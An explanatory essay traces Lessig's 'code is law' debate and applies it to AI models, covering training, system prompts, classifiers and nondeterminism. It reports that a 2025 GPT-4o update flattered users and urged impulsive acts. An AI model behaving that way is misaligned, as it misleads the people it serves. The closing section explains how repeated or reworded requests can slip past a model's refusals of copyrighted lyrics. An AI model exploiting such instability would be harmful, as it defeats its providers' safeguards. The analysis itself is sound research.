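# "Code is law": how software design regulates behaviour, from the early Internet to AI models

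## What does it mean to say that code is law?

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made the slogan "code is law" famous with his book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). ("Cyberspace" was the usual word in the 1990s for the Internet as a place where people meet and act.) He meant that the Internet's software and hardware determine much of what people can do there, as statutes determine much of what they may do elsewhere. His claim grew out of a narrower debate about whether law schools should teach Internet law at all. Lawyers have argued over the slogan ever since, and AI models are a new reason to do so. Developers train these models instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so it is unclear how far a claim about code applies to them.

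### The law of the horse

At a 1996 University of Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace, Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge who also taught at the university, argued that the field was not a distinct subject. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) recalled that a former dean, Gerhard Casper, had been proud that the law school offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Many cases concern people who sell horses, race them or are kicked by them, but general rules decide those cases, so a student will understand them better by studying property, commercial transactions and torts (the law of civil wrongs). Easterbrook thought the same of computer networks. He added that lawyers' beliefs about computers, including his own, were very likely false, and advised lawyers to work out a sound law of intellectual property and then apply it to computer networks.

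Lessig was in the audience for Easterbrook's talk and remembered an awkward silence followed by some polite applause. Three years later, in *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) accepted Easterbrook's test, that a special subject earns its place by throwing light on the whole of law, and argued that cyberspace passes it. He did not think every specialism would, and wrote, "I am not defending the law of the horse." He argued that an order backed by a threat is only one of the tools a society has for shaping behaviour, and that lawyers who study the Internet can hardly miss another, software design.

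Easterbrook's own talk contains a good illustration of Lessig's point. To make contracts cheap and spare authors and readers the trouble of bargaining over copies, he proposed a protocol in which each file would carry its own terms, and the computers at either end would read them, negotiate and pay automatically. A standards body might draw up, say, twenty sets of terms to choose from. Any arrangement outside the twenty would then be unavailable, and the people who drew up the list would have made it so without passing a law.

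### Four constraints on a driver

Lessig argued that four things regulate what a person does: law, social norms, markets and architecture. He used "architecture" to mean the features of a place, built or already there, that make some actions easy, hard or impossible. He first had physical places in mind, where a wall limits snooping and a railway line can separate two neighbourhoods. *Free Culture* (Lessig, 2004) uses speeding to illustrate all four.

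| Constraint | What holds the driver back | Who or what applies it | When it bites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A fine for breaking the speed limit | The state | After the act |
| Social norms | Angry neighbours, if the driver does 50 mph past the local school | The community | After the act |
| Market | The cost of petrol, since a fast car burns more | Sellers | During the act |
| Architecture | A speed bump, or a governor that caps the speed of a bus | The road or the engine | During the act |

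A driver is fined only after speeding, and often not at all, so a fine can deter speeding only if the driver knows the limit and expects to be caught. Norms are similar, although Lessig noted that people also absorb them, so a driver may slow down near a school even when nobody is watching. Price and architecture, by contrast, apply at the moment of the act, even to drivers who have never heard of the rule. As Lessig put it, "one doesn't walk through a brick wall only to be punished later on."

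Architecture varies in strength, though. A speed bump makes speeding unpleasant, but a driver can still choose to do it. A governor on a bus prevents it from going above a set speed. Much of the later argument about software is about whether a given program is more like the speed bump or the governor.

Lessig did not claim that his list was complete, but he insisted that the four constraints act together, so that a change in one alters how much the others are needed to limit behaviour. Copying music was his main example. Before the Internet, copying took equipment, time and money, so there was fairly little need for copyright law to limit it, and hardly anyone minded when teenagers taped each other's records. MP3 files and file-sharing then made copying easy and almost free. Copying was still prohibited, but most of the practical constraints that had supported the prohibition were gone. A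 government can also deliberately change the constraints other than law, for example by taxing petrol or ordering more speed bumps. Lessig called this indirect regulation.

### A place without a nature

Code constrains people online as architecture does in physical space. Lessig defined code as the rules and instructions embedded in the software and hardware that make cyberspace what it is. Code determines, for example, whether visitors need a password to enter a site and whether the site needs their permission to keep a record that links their visits to them. Users must accept these features as conditions of using the site. Lessig's definition ranges from the protocols that carry data between networks up to browsers and email programs, and he expected the most sophisticated regulation to happen in the upper layers.

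Many people who wrote about the Internet in the mid-1990s believed that no government could rule it. They thought state laws would have little effect because users were anonymous and the network crossed every border. John Perry Barlow, who had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, published a declaration of independence for cyberspace that told the governments of the world, "You have no sovereignty where we gather" (quoted in Lessig, *Code version 2.0*, 2006). *Law and Borders*, a 1996 article by the lawyers David Johnson and David Post, gave the belief a more scholarly form.

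The belief had some basis. Lessig's *On liberty in cyberspace* explains that the Internet's basic protocols pass data along with no record of what it contains or who, in real life, sent it, and a government that cannot find out who did what has trouble punishing anyone. *The Laws of Cyberspace* (Lessig, 1998) even called the network of 1995 "essentially unregulable". Lessig therefore agreed with his opponents about the Internet as it was, but not that it had to stay that way. "Cyberspace has no nature," he wrote in his reply to Easterbrook, meaning that people had designed it one way and could redesign it another. For example, AOL, then a leading online service, chose to limit its chat rooms to 23 people and could have chosen 230, though visitors were apt to take the limit for a fact about chat rooms.

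His best evidence came from two universities where he had taught. At Chicago, anyone could plug a machine into a wall socket and use the Internet anonymously. Harvard's network accepted only machines registered by university members, and administrators could trace what each machine did. Both networks ran on the same basic protocols, but they differed because of choices made by the people in charge. Chicago's provost, a free speech scholar, had decided that the university should respect anonymous speech as the US Constitution requires the government to, and the technicians built the network to allow it.

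This is a relatively clean comparison of similar institutions with identical protocols and opposite rules. It shows less about nations, because a university owns its cables and knows its members. A government that wanted everyone on the Internet to carry identification would need help from the people who write the software. Lessig thought governments could get that help, partly because two companies then made 90 percent of browsers.

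Post (2000) reviewed the book under the title *What Larry Doesn't Get*, which suggests that Post was unconvinced. In 2006 Lessig wrote that faith in an ungovernable Internet had faded, but admitted that some of his predictions had not come true, "yet". The most important was that digital identity systems would make the network ever easier to control. Friends had told him this was a "whopper" of a mistake, but he kept it in the second edition.

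### Forerunners, and some low bridges

Lessig took the idea from others and credited them. Reidenberg (1997), in *Lex Informatica*, had argued that technical capabilities and design choices impose rules on network users, and that policymakers should understand and encourage these rules. The Latin title echoes *lex mercatoria*, the customs medieval merchants used to settle disputes across borders. Grimmelmann (2005) considers the article the most important precursor of Lessig's version. Unlike Barlow, Reidenberg expected law to follow people online as a natural result of what they do and need, as Kaminski (2023) points out.

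Even earlier, *City of Bits* (1995), by the MIT architect William Mitchell, treated online spaces as a kind of city and described code as their law. "Control of code is power," Mitchell wrote, in a passage that Elon University's *Soft Cities* page reproduces. He also asked who would write the software and how they would be held accountable for it.

The political theorist Langdon Winner had made the same kind of claim about physical objects. His 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* drew on Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, the official who built New York's parks and parkways for decades. According to Caro, Moses had the overpasses on the roads to Long Island's beaches built too low for buses to keep out poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by bus. The story became the standard example of politics built into a physical object, and Lessig repeated it as fact.

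Scholars have since disputed it. In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges objected that parkway rules already barred buses, so the bridges kept out nobody whom the law would have let in, and that other roads led to the beaches. Caro's account does offer a possible reason to build low bridges anyway. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's aides, told him that politicians can always change a law, but that a bridge is very hard to tear down once it is up. In 2017 the planning historian Thomas Campanella compared clearances and found the overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway lower than those on similar parkways nearby. This fits Caro's story but doesn't prove it, and the claim about motive still rests largely on Shapiro's memory.

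How much the doubt matters depends on the use one makes of the story. A low arch stops a tall bus whatever the builder had in mind, so the general point that architecture regulates is safe. Lessig, however, told the story to show that officials can hide a policy inside a structure and escape the political cost. For that purpose the motive is the whole case, and the bridges are shaky evidence. (His contrasting example was a speed bump on the road to an airport terminal, which hides nothing, since nobody supposes that nature put it there.)

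### Doing law's work without being law

Lawyers objected to the slogan from the start. As Lessig reported the objection, a legal limit on pollution reflects the values of the society that imposed it, and people can recognise it as a deliberate rule, whereas a constraint in software may not reflect any such decision. He granted this and other differences, but asked readers to ignore them "for a bit" to see what they might learn.

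The slogan means that code can control behaviour, as law does. Code keeps some people out, makes others identify themselves and makes certain actions impossible, which a legislature might otherwise try to achieve by threatening punishment. The slogan does not mean that a program has legal validity. Software that lets someone copy a song does not make the copying lawful, and a digital lock that stops a critic from copying a film clip does not make the critic's use of the clip an infringement. Such locks have legal backing only where a legislature has provided it, as the US Congress did in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids people to break the technical protections on copyrighted works. Lessig objected that the act protects the code more than the copyright, because it also forbids breaking a lock for a use that copyright law permits.

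Lessig meant "code is law" as a warning. He argued that the Internet would be regulated even if government stayed out of it, because "people write the code", and that the only open question was whether the public would have a say in what they wrote. Some blockchain developers later took the slogan literally, as a promise that a program's output would settle any dispute about the program.

### Some terms for AI models

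Lessig's programmers wrote explicit rules, but the developers of AI models such as the ones behind ChatGPT mostly do not. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with a user's text to produce a response. The weights are set by training rather than chosen by a programmer. A computer runs the model on enormous numbers of examples, and later on tasks that people or other programs grade, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired kind of response more likely. Companies that offer a model to the public usually add controls around it. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions in ordinary language, such as to discuss only the company's products, before the user writes anything. A safety classifier is a separate program or model that screens users' messages or the model's responses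 and can block either.

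## How does control by software differ from control by law or by walls?

Lessig classed software as a kind of architecture, alongside walls and speed bumps. In *Regulation by Software* (2005), James Grimmelmann argued that software should count as a separate kind of constraint, because it works unattended, as a wall does, yet can apply rules as detailed as a statute's.

### Automated, immediate and plastic

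Software, like a locked door, is both automated and immediate. Once a programmer has finished a program, it runs without her. A court needs judges, lawyers and marshals for every case, but a program handles one more case at almost no cost. Software also constrains users immediately, as Lessig had said of architecture in general, so nobody has to threaten them with fines to stop them from writing letters on a calculator program.

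Unlike a door, software can enforce almost any rule that programmers can describe precisely. Grimmelmann imagined a virtual drinks machine that gives all its cans to anyone who pays ten cents during a five-minute window just before 4 a.m. on a certain Wednesday each month, and then presses the cola button three times within eight seconds. A bricklayer couldn't build that rule into a wall, and if a legislature wrote it into a statute, people would have to apply it.

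Lessig had already said that cyberspace can take many forms. Grimmelmann's contribution was to work out what follows when a software rule can be very detailed and still need nobody to enforce it.

### Four consequences

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix outcomes in advance, from standards, which leave a judge to weigh the circumstances. "Do not exceed 55 mph" is a rule and "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. Software applies rules. A driver rushing someone to hospital can explain the emergency to a judge, but a program's result depends only on the facts its programmer thought relevant when she wrote it. If she changes her mind, she can change the result only for later cases. Software rules can also become too complicated for anyone to state. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, followed its program exactly, but its programmers were weaker players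 than the machine and could not have explained why it gave up a pawn.

Software can also be opaque. Judges usually give reasons, whereas the user of a program learns only that one action worked and another did not. She may not even realise that someone made a decision. Most streaming players in 2005, for example, had no way to save a song or film. Their makers had left the feature out on purpose, usually for the benefit of copyright holders, but users could easily assume that this was just how streaming worked. Unfair treatment is also hard to spot, because each user sees only her own case.

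People cannot ignore a software rule, even when everyone affected agrees that it is wrong. Here Grimmelmann drew on the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who showed that close-knit groups often settle matters by custom without knowing the law. Whalers had at least three customs for deciding which ship owned a whale, and chose between them according to the kind of whale and local conditions. Courts became involved only if somebody sued. A program that allots domain names, or swords in an online game, settles ownership at once. Players who would have settled it differently have to undo the result, and the programmer may never learn that they did.

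Finally, software can fail suddenly. Programmers have opened security holes in operating systems by typing one equals sign where they needed two. A judge faced with an absurd result will look for a way to avoid it, but a program will crash or carry on. Someone who tries a legal loophole may wait years to learn whether it works, while a hacker can test an idea in milliseconds and then have a computer repeat it on a million machines.

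### Why auctions suit software

Grimmelmann tested two uses of software against these four consequences and found that it suited online markets. Traders want fixed rules about bids and offers, and have little need for a judge's discretion in deciding who bid the most. The company running the market usually takes a fee and does not trade itself, so it gains from explaining its rules and keeping its own preferences out of them. eBay gave the winning bidder and the seller each other's email addresses so they could settle the shipping and sort out a mistaken sale. A crash did little harm because the goods were with the sellers, not on eBay's servers. After an outage of two hours or more, eBay extended the affected auctions by a day.

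A reader commenting on *Regulation by Software*, a post on Princeton's technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker, pointed out that few people will bother to reverse a $10 sale, since the effort is worth more than the item. Many wrong results will therefore stand, which seems tolerable when the sums are small. Stock exchanges, which Grimmelmann also counted as a good fit for regulation by software, look like a harder case, because a fault there can move prices. Grimmelmann noted that some people blamed computerised trading for the crash of 1987.

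### Copy protection and fair use

Lessig had worried about software that controls copying. A bookseller could offer a discount to customers who promise to read a book only once, but could not check that they kept the promise. "Trusted systems", which enforce a seller's terms on each digital copy, could limit how often a customer reads a work and whether she may paste from it or send it to a friend. Copyright law limits owners' control, because copyrights expire and the law allows fair use. In a passage that Post quotes, Lessig wrote that nothing obliges owners to include such limits in private code.

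Fair use is the American doctrine that lets people copy from a work without permission for purposes such as criticism or parody. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Software is bad at applying standards like this one.

Online music stores of 2005, such as iTunes, sold songs as encrypted files that only the store's own program could play. The program did not give customers access to the decrypted song, because they could have passed it on to friends. This also stopped a reviewer from putting twenty seconds of the song into a review. The program could not distinguish a reviewer from a pirate, since they differ in what they do with the copy later. It had to allow or block the copy before then, whereas a court could judge the finished review.

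Grimmelmann did not think this settled the matter. Many people find the four factors so unpredictable that they would prefer a clear rule if it allowed plenty of copying. Lessig complained that fair use in America simply means "the right to hire a lawyer". A program could apply a generous and detailed rule, but the seller chooses the rule and has little reason to be generous.

Copy protection did worse on the other three points. One electronic edition of the US Constitution could not be printed, some songs stopped playing when their buyers moved abroad, and some DVDs did not let viewers skip the previews. Buyers could not tell whether the makers had intended these restrictions. People who moved abroad with their music had not broken copyright law, but they could not ignore the program as they could have ignored a law that did not apply to them.

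Users also had good reason to break copy protection, and they needed to succeed only once. After a customer made an unprotected copy of a song, she and anyone she gave it to could play it without the store's program. A Norwegian teenager defeated the protection on DVDs with a short program. Grimmelmann doubted that any copy-protection system had withstood a serious attack.

He therefore read the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans tools for breaking digital locks, as an admission that the locks could not hold by themselves. Cohn and Grimmelmann (2003), in *Seven Ways in Which Code Equals Law*, also complained that litigants had used the act to frighten professors and to attack products that had little to do with music piracy, such as toner cartridges and garage-door openers.

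By 2009 Apple had dropped copy protection from iTunes. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2009), a debate held ten years after Lessig's book came out, the policy analyst Adam Thierer cited the failure of copy protection as evidence against Lessig's warning of "perfect control". This is a fair objection, but copy protection that pirates break can still stop an ordinary customer from making a lawful copy, so it may have done harm even though it failed.

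### Who should choose the code?

Post accepted that code shapes what people can do and carries values, but he denied that the public should therefore choose the code collectively. English also constrains how people think and deal with one another, he argued, but nobody wants a "Ministry of Semantic Propriety" to plan it. English changes through the choices of its speakers, and Post thought code should develop the same way. Customers who want to browse before they buy will favour the sellers who let them, as they do with bookshops.

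The two men had already argued over a real case. The Mail Abuse Prevention System kept a list of Internet providers that its managers thought were helping spammers, and providers that subscribed to the list could delete all mail to and from those on it. Lessig called the people behind such lists vigilantes. Post saw them as activists offering a service that providers were free to refuse. However, the people whose mail disappeared had not necessarily chosen the filtering. Post himself explained that if his university subscribed, his messages to a friend at a listed provider would vanish, whatever either of them thought of the list.

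English is also a poor model because nobody owns it. A speaker can coin a word without permission, but a user who dislikes a program must find another, and there may be few to choose from. Post said Lessig had merely assumed that commerce would leave code in the hands of a few large companies. Mayer-Schönberger (2008), in *Demystifying Lessig*, later cited figures that put Microsoft's browser at 72 percent of the market and Google at 80 percent of web searches. Users also cannot compare programs by rules that they cannot see.

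Collective choice has a patchy record too. In the 2009 debate the journalist Declan McCullagh reviewed what Congress had done since Lessig's book, including passing an anti-spam law that in effect legalised bulk junk mail. Post's argument seems strongest where people can see the rules and switch easily, and much weaker where one company has most of the users.

Post thought that Lessig distrusted markets, but Mayer-Schönberger thought that he relied on them too heavily, by treating citizens as customers who need plenty of options and good information. On privacy, Lessig initially proposed giving people a property right in their personal data, which they could sell. Mayer-Schönberger preferred the European idea that people keep a say in how others use their data even after handing it over. Lessig has a weaker answer to this criticism than to Post's, since a wide choice of products does not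 give anyone a part in making the rules.

Mayer-Schönberger also accused Lessig of technological determinism, the belief that technology determines how society changes. His example was cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a returning browser. In Lessig's account, Netscape, an early browser company, invented them for commerce, and tracking followed. According to Mayer-Schönberger, Netscape's engineers meant cookies to disappear when the user closed the browser. Online shops found that they could make cookies last longer, and privacy advocates objected. In 1997 the engineers wrote a new standard, and browsers gained controls for refusing cookies, although no legal threat prompted the change and the companies had no obvious commercial reason to make it.

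This is a good correction to Lessig's history, but it weakens his main claim less, because the browser's design still determined at every stage what a website could learn about its visitors. Lessig was also not a strict determinist, since he said cyberspace had no nature and asked the public to choose what it should become.

### Code as a way round the law

People subject to a law can also write code to avoid it. Wu (2003), in *When Code Isn't Law*, compared the programmer to a tax lawyer, who rearranges a client's activities to fit a gap in the law. To show why avoidance appeals to people, he gave the example of a driver for whom going 80 mph in a 55 mph zone is worth $50, but who has a 20 percent chance of a $500 fine. Speeding would cost her $100 on average, so she obeys. If she can buy a perfect radar detector for $40, she comes out $10 ahead by speeding.

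She could campaign against the speed limit instead. If a successful campaign costs $100,000 and there are 100,000 drivers, each would need to pay only $1 for a benefit worth $50. But drivers who paid nothing would benefit from repeal too, so each has a reason to let others pay. A radar detector, by contrast, benefits only its buyer. Wu concluded that organised groups will lobby to change a law, while scattered groups will look for a device to avoid it.

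Wu's main example was file sharing. Copyright owners had enforced their rights mainly against the businesses that could distribute works on a large scale. Programs such as KaZaA let listeners swap songs directly, so the owners now had to pursue large numbers of individuals, and most people saw little wrong with copying at home. Wu did not expect code to undermine law generally, because few other laws depend so much on middlemen and have so little moral support.

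His argument adds to Lessig's more than it refutes it, since code helps people avoid a law by changing what they can do. Wagner (2004), in *On Software Regulation*, combined the two ideas under the phrase "code meets law". Owners with weak legal rights have more reason to build technical locks, so repealing a law may increase control overall. Wagner was wary of this because software has no safety valve, such as a third party who can temper an extreme result.

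### Toothpicks and tennis shoes

A more basic objection is that the slogan is too broad to mean much. In *Code Is Law, Or Is It?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Orin Kerr wrote that if law is whatever regulates behaviour, then physics, greed and human eyesight are law too. Other sceptics gave toothpicks and squeaky tennis shoes as further examples. A reply on Freedom to Tinker cited Grimmelmann's four consequences, which set software apart from ordinary objects. One commenter still asked why the hidden effects of software deserve attention if nobody cares about the obvious effects of shoes.

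Whether a design counts as control depends on what its designer is trying to do. A shoemaker whose shoes squeak is not trying to control where people walk, but the seller of a copy-protected song does mean to control what the buyer does with it. Gravity has no designer whom anyone could ask to change it. Still, saying that code "regulates" behaviour proves nothing by itself. Anyone who objects to a piece of code has to name what it prevents and explain why people should be free to do it.

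### A checklist

Grimmelmann meant his four consequences as a test for any proposed use of software. If none of them matters much for the task, software suits it. If one does, the designer should ask whether a remedy exists and what its drawbacks would be. For copy protection, some people proposed an override that would let a reviewer openly bypass the lock, leaving the law to deal with any misuse. The test fits programs whose rules someone has written out. The first consequence fits a trained AI model less well, because nobody has specified the model's response to each case.

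| Consequence | Question to ask | What may reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Software applies rules without judgment | Will some cases need an exception that nobody can foresee? | An override, or an appeal to a person |
| Software need not be transparent | Can users learn the rule, and who chose it, before they run into it? | Published rules and prompt answers to complaints |
| People cannot ignore software | If everyone affected thinks the result is wrong, how much trouble is it to undo? | A cheap way for them to reverse it |
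| Software can fail suddenly | What is lost if it breaks or someone breaks it, and who will notice? | Human monitoring, a backup plan, and valuables kept out of the program's reach |

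## How does training an AI model differ from writing a program?

Several layers shape each reply from ChatGPT and similar products. Programmers write some in code, and other staff write some in ordinary English. Training produces the rest. Developers choose the training texts and the grading, but not the individual replies.

### How developers set the weights

Training starts with pretraining, in which a program runs the model over a vast amount of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Predicting the next token well takes a good deal of grammar and general knowledge, so the model learns these without anyone listing them. It may also memorise whole passages word for word, including song lyrics, if they occur often enough in the text. At this stage the model continues whatever text it receives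 and does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them.

Those habits come from later training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good replies written by people or by existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of "reward signals" scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI also decides how much each signal counts, which greatly affects the result.

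Developers also write principles for the model. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out rules along with sample replies. In one sample from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The good reply lists some, and the poor one is "I can't help with that." The document somewhat resembles a statute with worked cases, but it takes effect differently from a statute or a program. A computer executes a program's text, whereas the Model Spec influences the weights only to the extent that OpenAI's staff turn it into examples and scores, and agreement with it is one of several considerations in the scoring.

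This is why Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) argued in *When code isn't law* that regulators cannot directly analyse, specify or audit AI models against regulations as they could earlier technologies. They wrote that behaviour emerges from training rather than from intentional design. This is slightly overstated, because developers have definite intentions and test for them, but an auditor would find no rule about shoplifting in the file of weights.

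### What surrounds the weights

A system prompt is the easiest layer to change, since a business can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. OpenAI's first Model Spec gives the example of a maths tutor for a 14- or 15-year-old, where the developer tells the model to offer hints without giving the full solution. If the pupil demands the answer, the model should still follow the developer's instructions. A program places these instructions ahead of the pupil's message every time, but whether the model then withholds the answer depends on its training.

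Safety classifiers often combine a trained model with an ordinary program. The model, which might screen for song lyrics or bomb-making instructions, gives each message a score, and the program blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. Programmers chose the threshold and what happens above it, but nobody wrote the rules that determine a message's score.

An AI agent is a model connected to software through which it can act, for example by sending emails or running commands. Agents need a further layer of control, and the program around the model provides it by fixing which tools and files the agent can reach. If that program gives an agent no connection to the company's bank account, the agent can't pay an invoice, however the request is worded. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further, extending a contract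 written as executable code into the operating code of a robotic guard dog named Fluffy so that people can audit the reasons for its actions. Written rules can also be wrong. Of the four translations into code that the paper discusses, three ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong norm.

| Layer | Who makes it, and how | Is it code in Lessig's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Developers choose the text, and a training program sets the weights | The training program is, but the weights contain no rule that anyone wrote |
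| Example answers and grades | People and other models supply them, and training adjusts the weights | No, although developers use them to steer |
| Written principles | The developer's staff write them in ordinary language | No, since they work through training |
| System prompt | The provider or a business writes it in ordinary language | The program that inserts it is, but the wording is not |
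| Safety classifier | Developers usually train it, and programmers set the threshold | Partly |
| An agent's permissions | Programmers write them | Yes |

On a loose reading of Lessig, all weights count as code, because they are part of a product's software and help determine what users can do. His argument, however, relied on somebody having put the rules there, as somebody at AOL had picked the limit for its chat rooms. Training can put a tendency to respond in a certain way, or a trained disposition, into a model's weights. That disposition may not match anything the developers decided.

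### An update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

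An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 70 percent of the total, the frank reply wins by 7.1 to 6.9. At 60 percent, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. The engineer who changed the weighting may only have wanted the model to pay more attention to complaints.

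Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but its automated tests looked good and a small trial group of users liked the new version. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update despite the testers' doubts, and later said this was the wrong decision. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and the staff did not want it, yet millions of people got a sycophantic model. People did choose the new signal and the release, however, and they are answerable for both.

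Conventional software also does things that nobody intended, as when a programmer types one equals sign instead of two, but an engineer who finds the mistake can correct it and leave the rest alone. OpenAI had no faulty line to correct, so it first changed the system prompt, late on the Sunday night, and then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous model. Its explanation was also tentative. In a statement of 29 April, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. By 2 May it thought that several changes "may have played a part". Outsiders cannot check either account because they cannot inspect the reward signals.

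### Same question, different answer

Another objection to applying Lessig's slogan to AI concerns chance. In *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) pointed out that writers on "code as law" usually have if/then rules in mind, where the program does the same specified thing whenever a user meets the condition. Machine learning (the family of methods that includes training AI models) involves chance, so its results can vary.

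A process is called non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs. It is stochastic if probability theory can also describe the outcomes. Drawing from a shuffled pack of cards is stochastic because the next card is unknown but its odds can be calculated. Training is partly stochastic by design. For example, the program draws examples from the data at random, and an engineer can repeat the same draw by reusing the "seed", the number from which the program generates its random choices. Training also varies in unintended ways for which nobody has reliable odds. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, works out how to do the calculations fastest while it is running, and the engineer's code cannot control some of the randomness in the hardware.

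Their main example is a lender that trains a model to predict credit scores. Training is not deterministic, so if the lender ran the same training code many times on different samples of its data, it would get many slightly different models. Some might give two applicants, Ann and Bob, the same score, and others might give them very different scores. There is no true credit score the lender could use to check which models are right. Once the lender picks a model, though, that model is deterministic and will give Ann the same score every time.

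Differences between the models can have legal consequences. Cooper and colleagues cite experiments in which Shangshu Qian and others repeatedly trained models with identical procedures, data and seeds. Measures of the models' fairness still varied by up to 12.6 percent, and in some cases one model met an American legal threshold for fairness while another trained the same way did not.

They therefore conclude that machine learning code is "lawless", a word they borrow from the legal scholar Jack Balkin. They concede that judges also differ, and that one judge may decide similar cases differently. But they argue that law remains largely predictable, that officials must answer for their decisions, and that the legal system treats contradictions as faults to remove.

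The premises seem right to me only for part of the conclusion.

Nobody can tell from the lender's training code what score Ann will get, so training does break the link between the code a programmer writes and the result a person gets. But the finished model that scores Ann is as fixed as any other program. Adding randomness would not remove its control over her either. An airport program that picks passengers for a search by lottery still controls who goes through, and Cooper and colleagues note that randomised programs are older than the Internet. Lessig also made a narrower claim than the one they test, since he never held that code shares law's virtues, such as giving reasons and hearing appeals.

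The training code does not contain the rule that the model follows. In *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, Aiersilan (2026) looks for the regulator in the design choices behind medical AI: the training data, the measure of error that training reduces, and the interface that a doctor sees. The April update fits this account, because the decisive choice there concerned a reward signal. Aiersilan adds that Lessig's reasoning does not apply straightforwardly to systems whose outputs vary.

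The output of today's language models varies more visibly than a credit score does, because of sampling. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a separate program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. At temperature zero the program always picks the most likely token, so the same question should produce the same reply.

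A language model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero, the setting at which it is supposed to choose the most probable next token every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a large open-weight model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

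The cause was rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers handle many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order of the additions, so a user's reply can depend on how busy the server is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are especially prone to this, since a small early difference can change the rest of the working.

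Engineers can remove this variation. When the researchers fixed the order of the calculations, all 1,000 replies matched, although in a separate speed test the fix slowed a batch of work from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports repeatable replies even with random sampling switched on, by using a fixed seed for each request, with an average slowdown of about 34 percent. Much of the variation that users see therefore comes from choices about speed and variety in ordinary code, the kind of choices Lessig described.

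Variation matters more when it affects whether the model helps at all. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models (7 to 12 billion weights, no system prompt), 20 times each, with different seeds and temperatures. Depending on the model, responses to 18 to 28 percent of the requests varied between refusal, a partial answer and a full one. At temperature zero, responses to 5 to 12 percent still varied, though partly because the AI judge occasionally gave identical texts different labels. Larger commercial models may be more consistent.

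### A request for song lyrics

Suppose someone wants the full lyrics of a recent hit. Copyright law forbids copying them without permission, but the publisher has to find the copy and sue, and a judge then considers what the copier did. A critic who quoted two lines has a much better defence than a website that printed the whole song.

A software lock acts before a copy is made. For example, a filter could block any reply that contains more than twelve consecutive words from a database of lyrics. It will stop a critic from getting a thirteen-word quotation, and it will allow an entire song if every tenth word is misspelt. But its results are consistent, and a programmer who thinks twelve is too strict can change the number.

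A trained model has no such number. Pretraining may have left the lyrics in its weights, and later training has made it less likely to print them. OpenAI's first Model Spec used song lyrics as an example for its rule about respecting creators' rights, as thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. A model with this training may well discuss the song, or quote a line for a user who says she is reviewing it, but it may also print all the lyrics.

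Take a made-up model that declines 98 percent of requests for full lyrics. Out of a million requests, it lets 20,000 through. How easily a determined user can be among them depends on how the failures are spread:

- If every request has the same 2 percent chance of success, a user who asks five times has about a 10 percent chance of getting the lyrics.
- If the model always declines 900,000 of the requests but declines the other 100,000, which have some unusual wording, only 80 percent of the time, it still lets 20,000 through. A user who hits on such a wording and asks five times now has a 67 percent chance.

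Larsen's results look more like the second case. Among requests that ever got a full answer, the median expected number of attempts needed to get one was two. Copyright requests were by far the least stable. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies fell into the same category. By this measure, 89 percent of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the models' training gave clear guidance on self-harm but left it unclear whether copying counts as harm.

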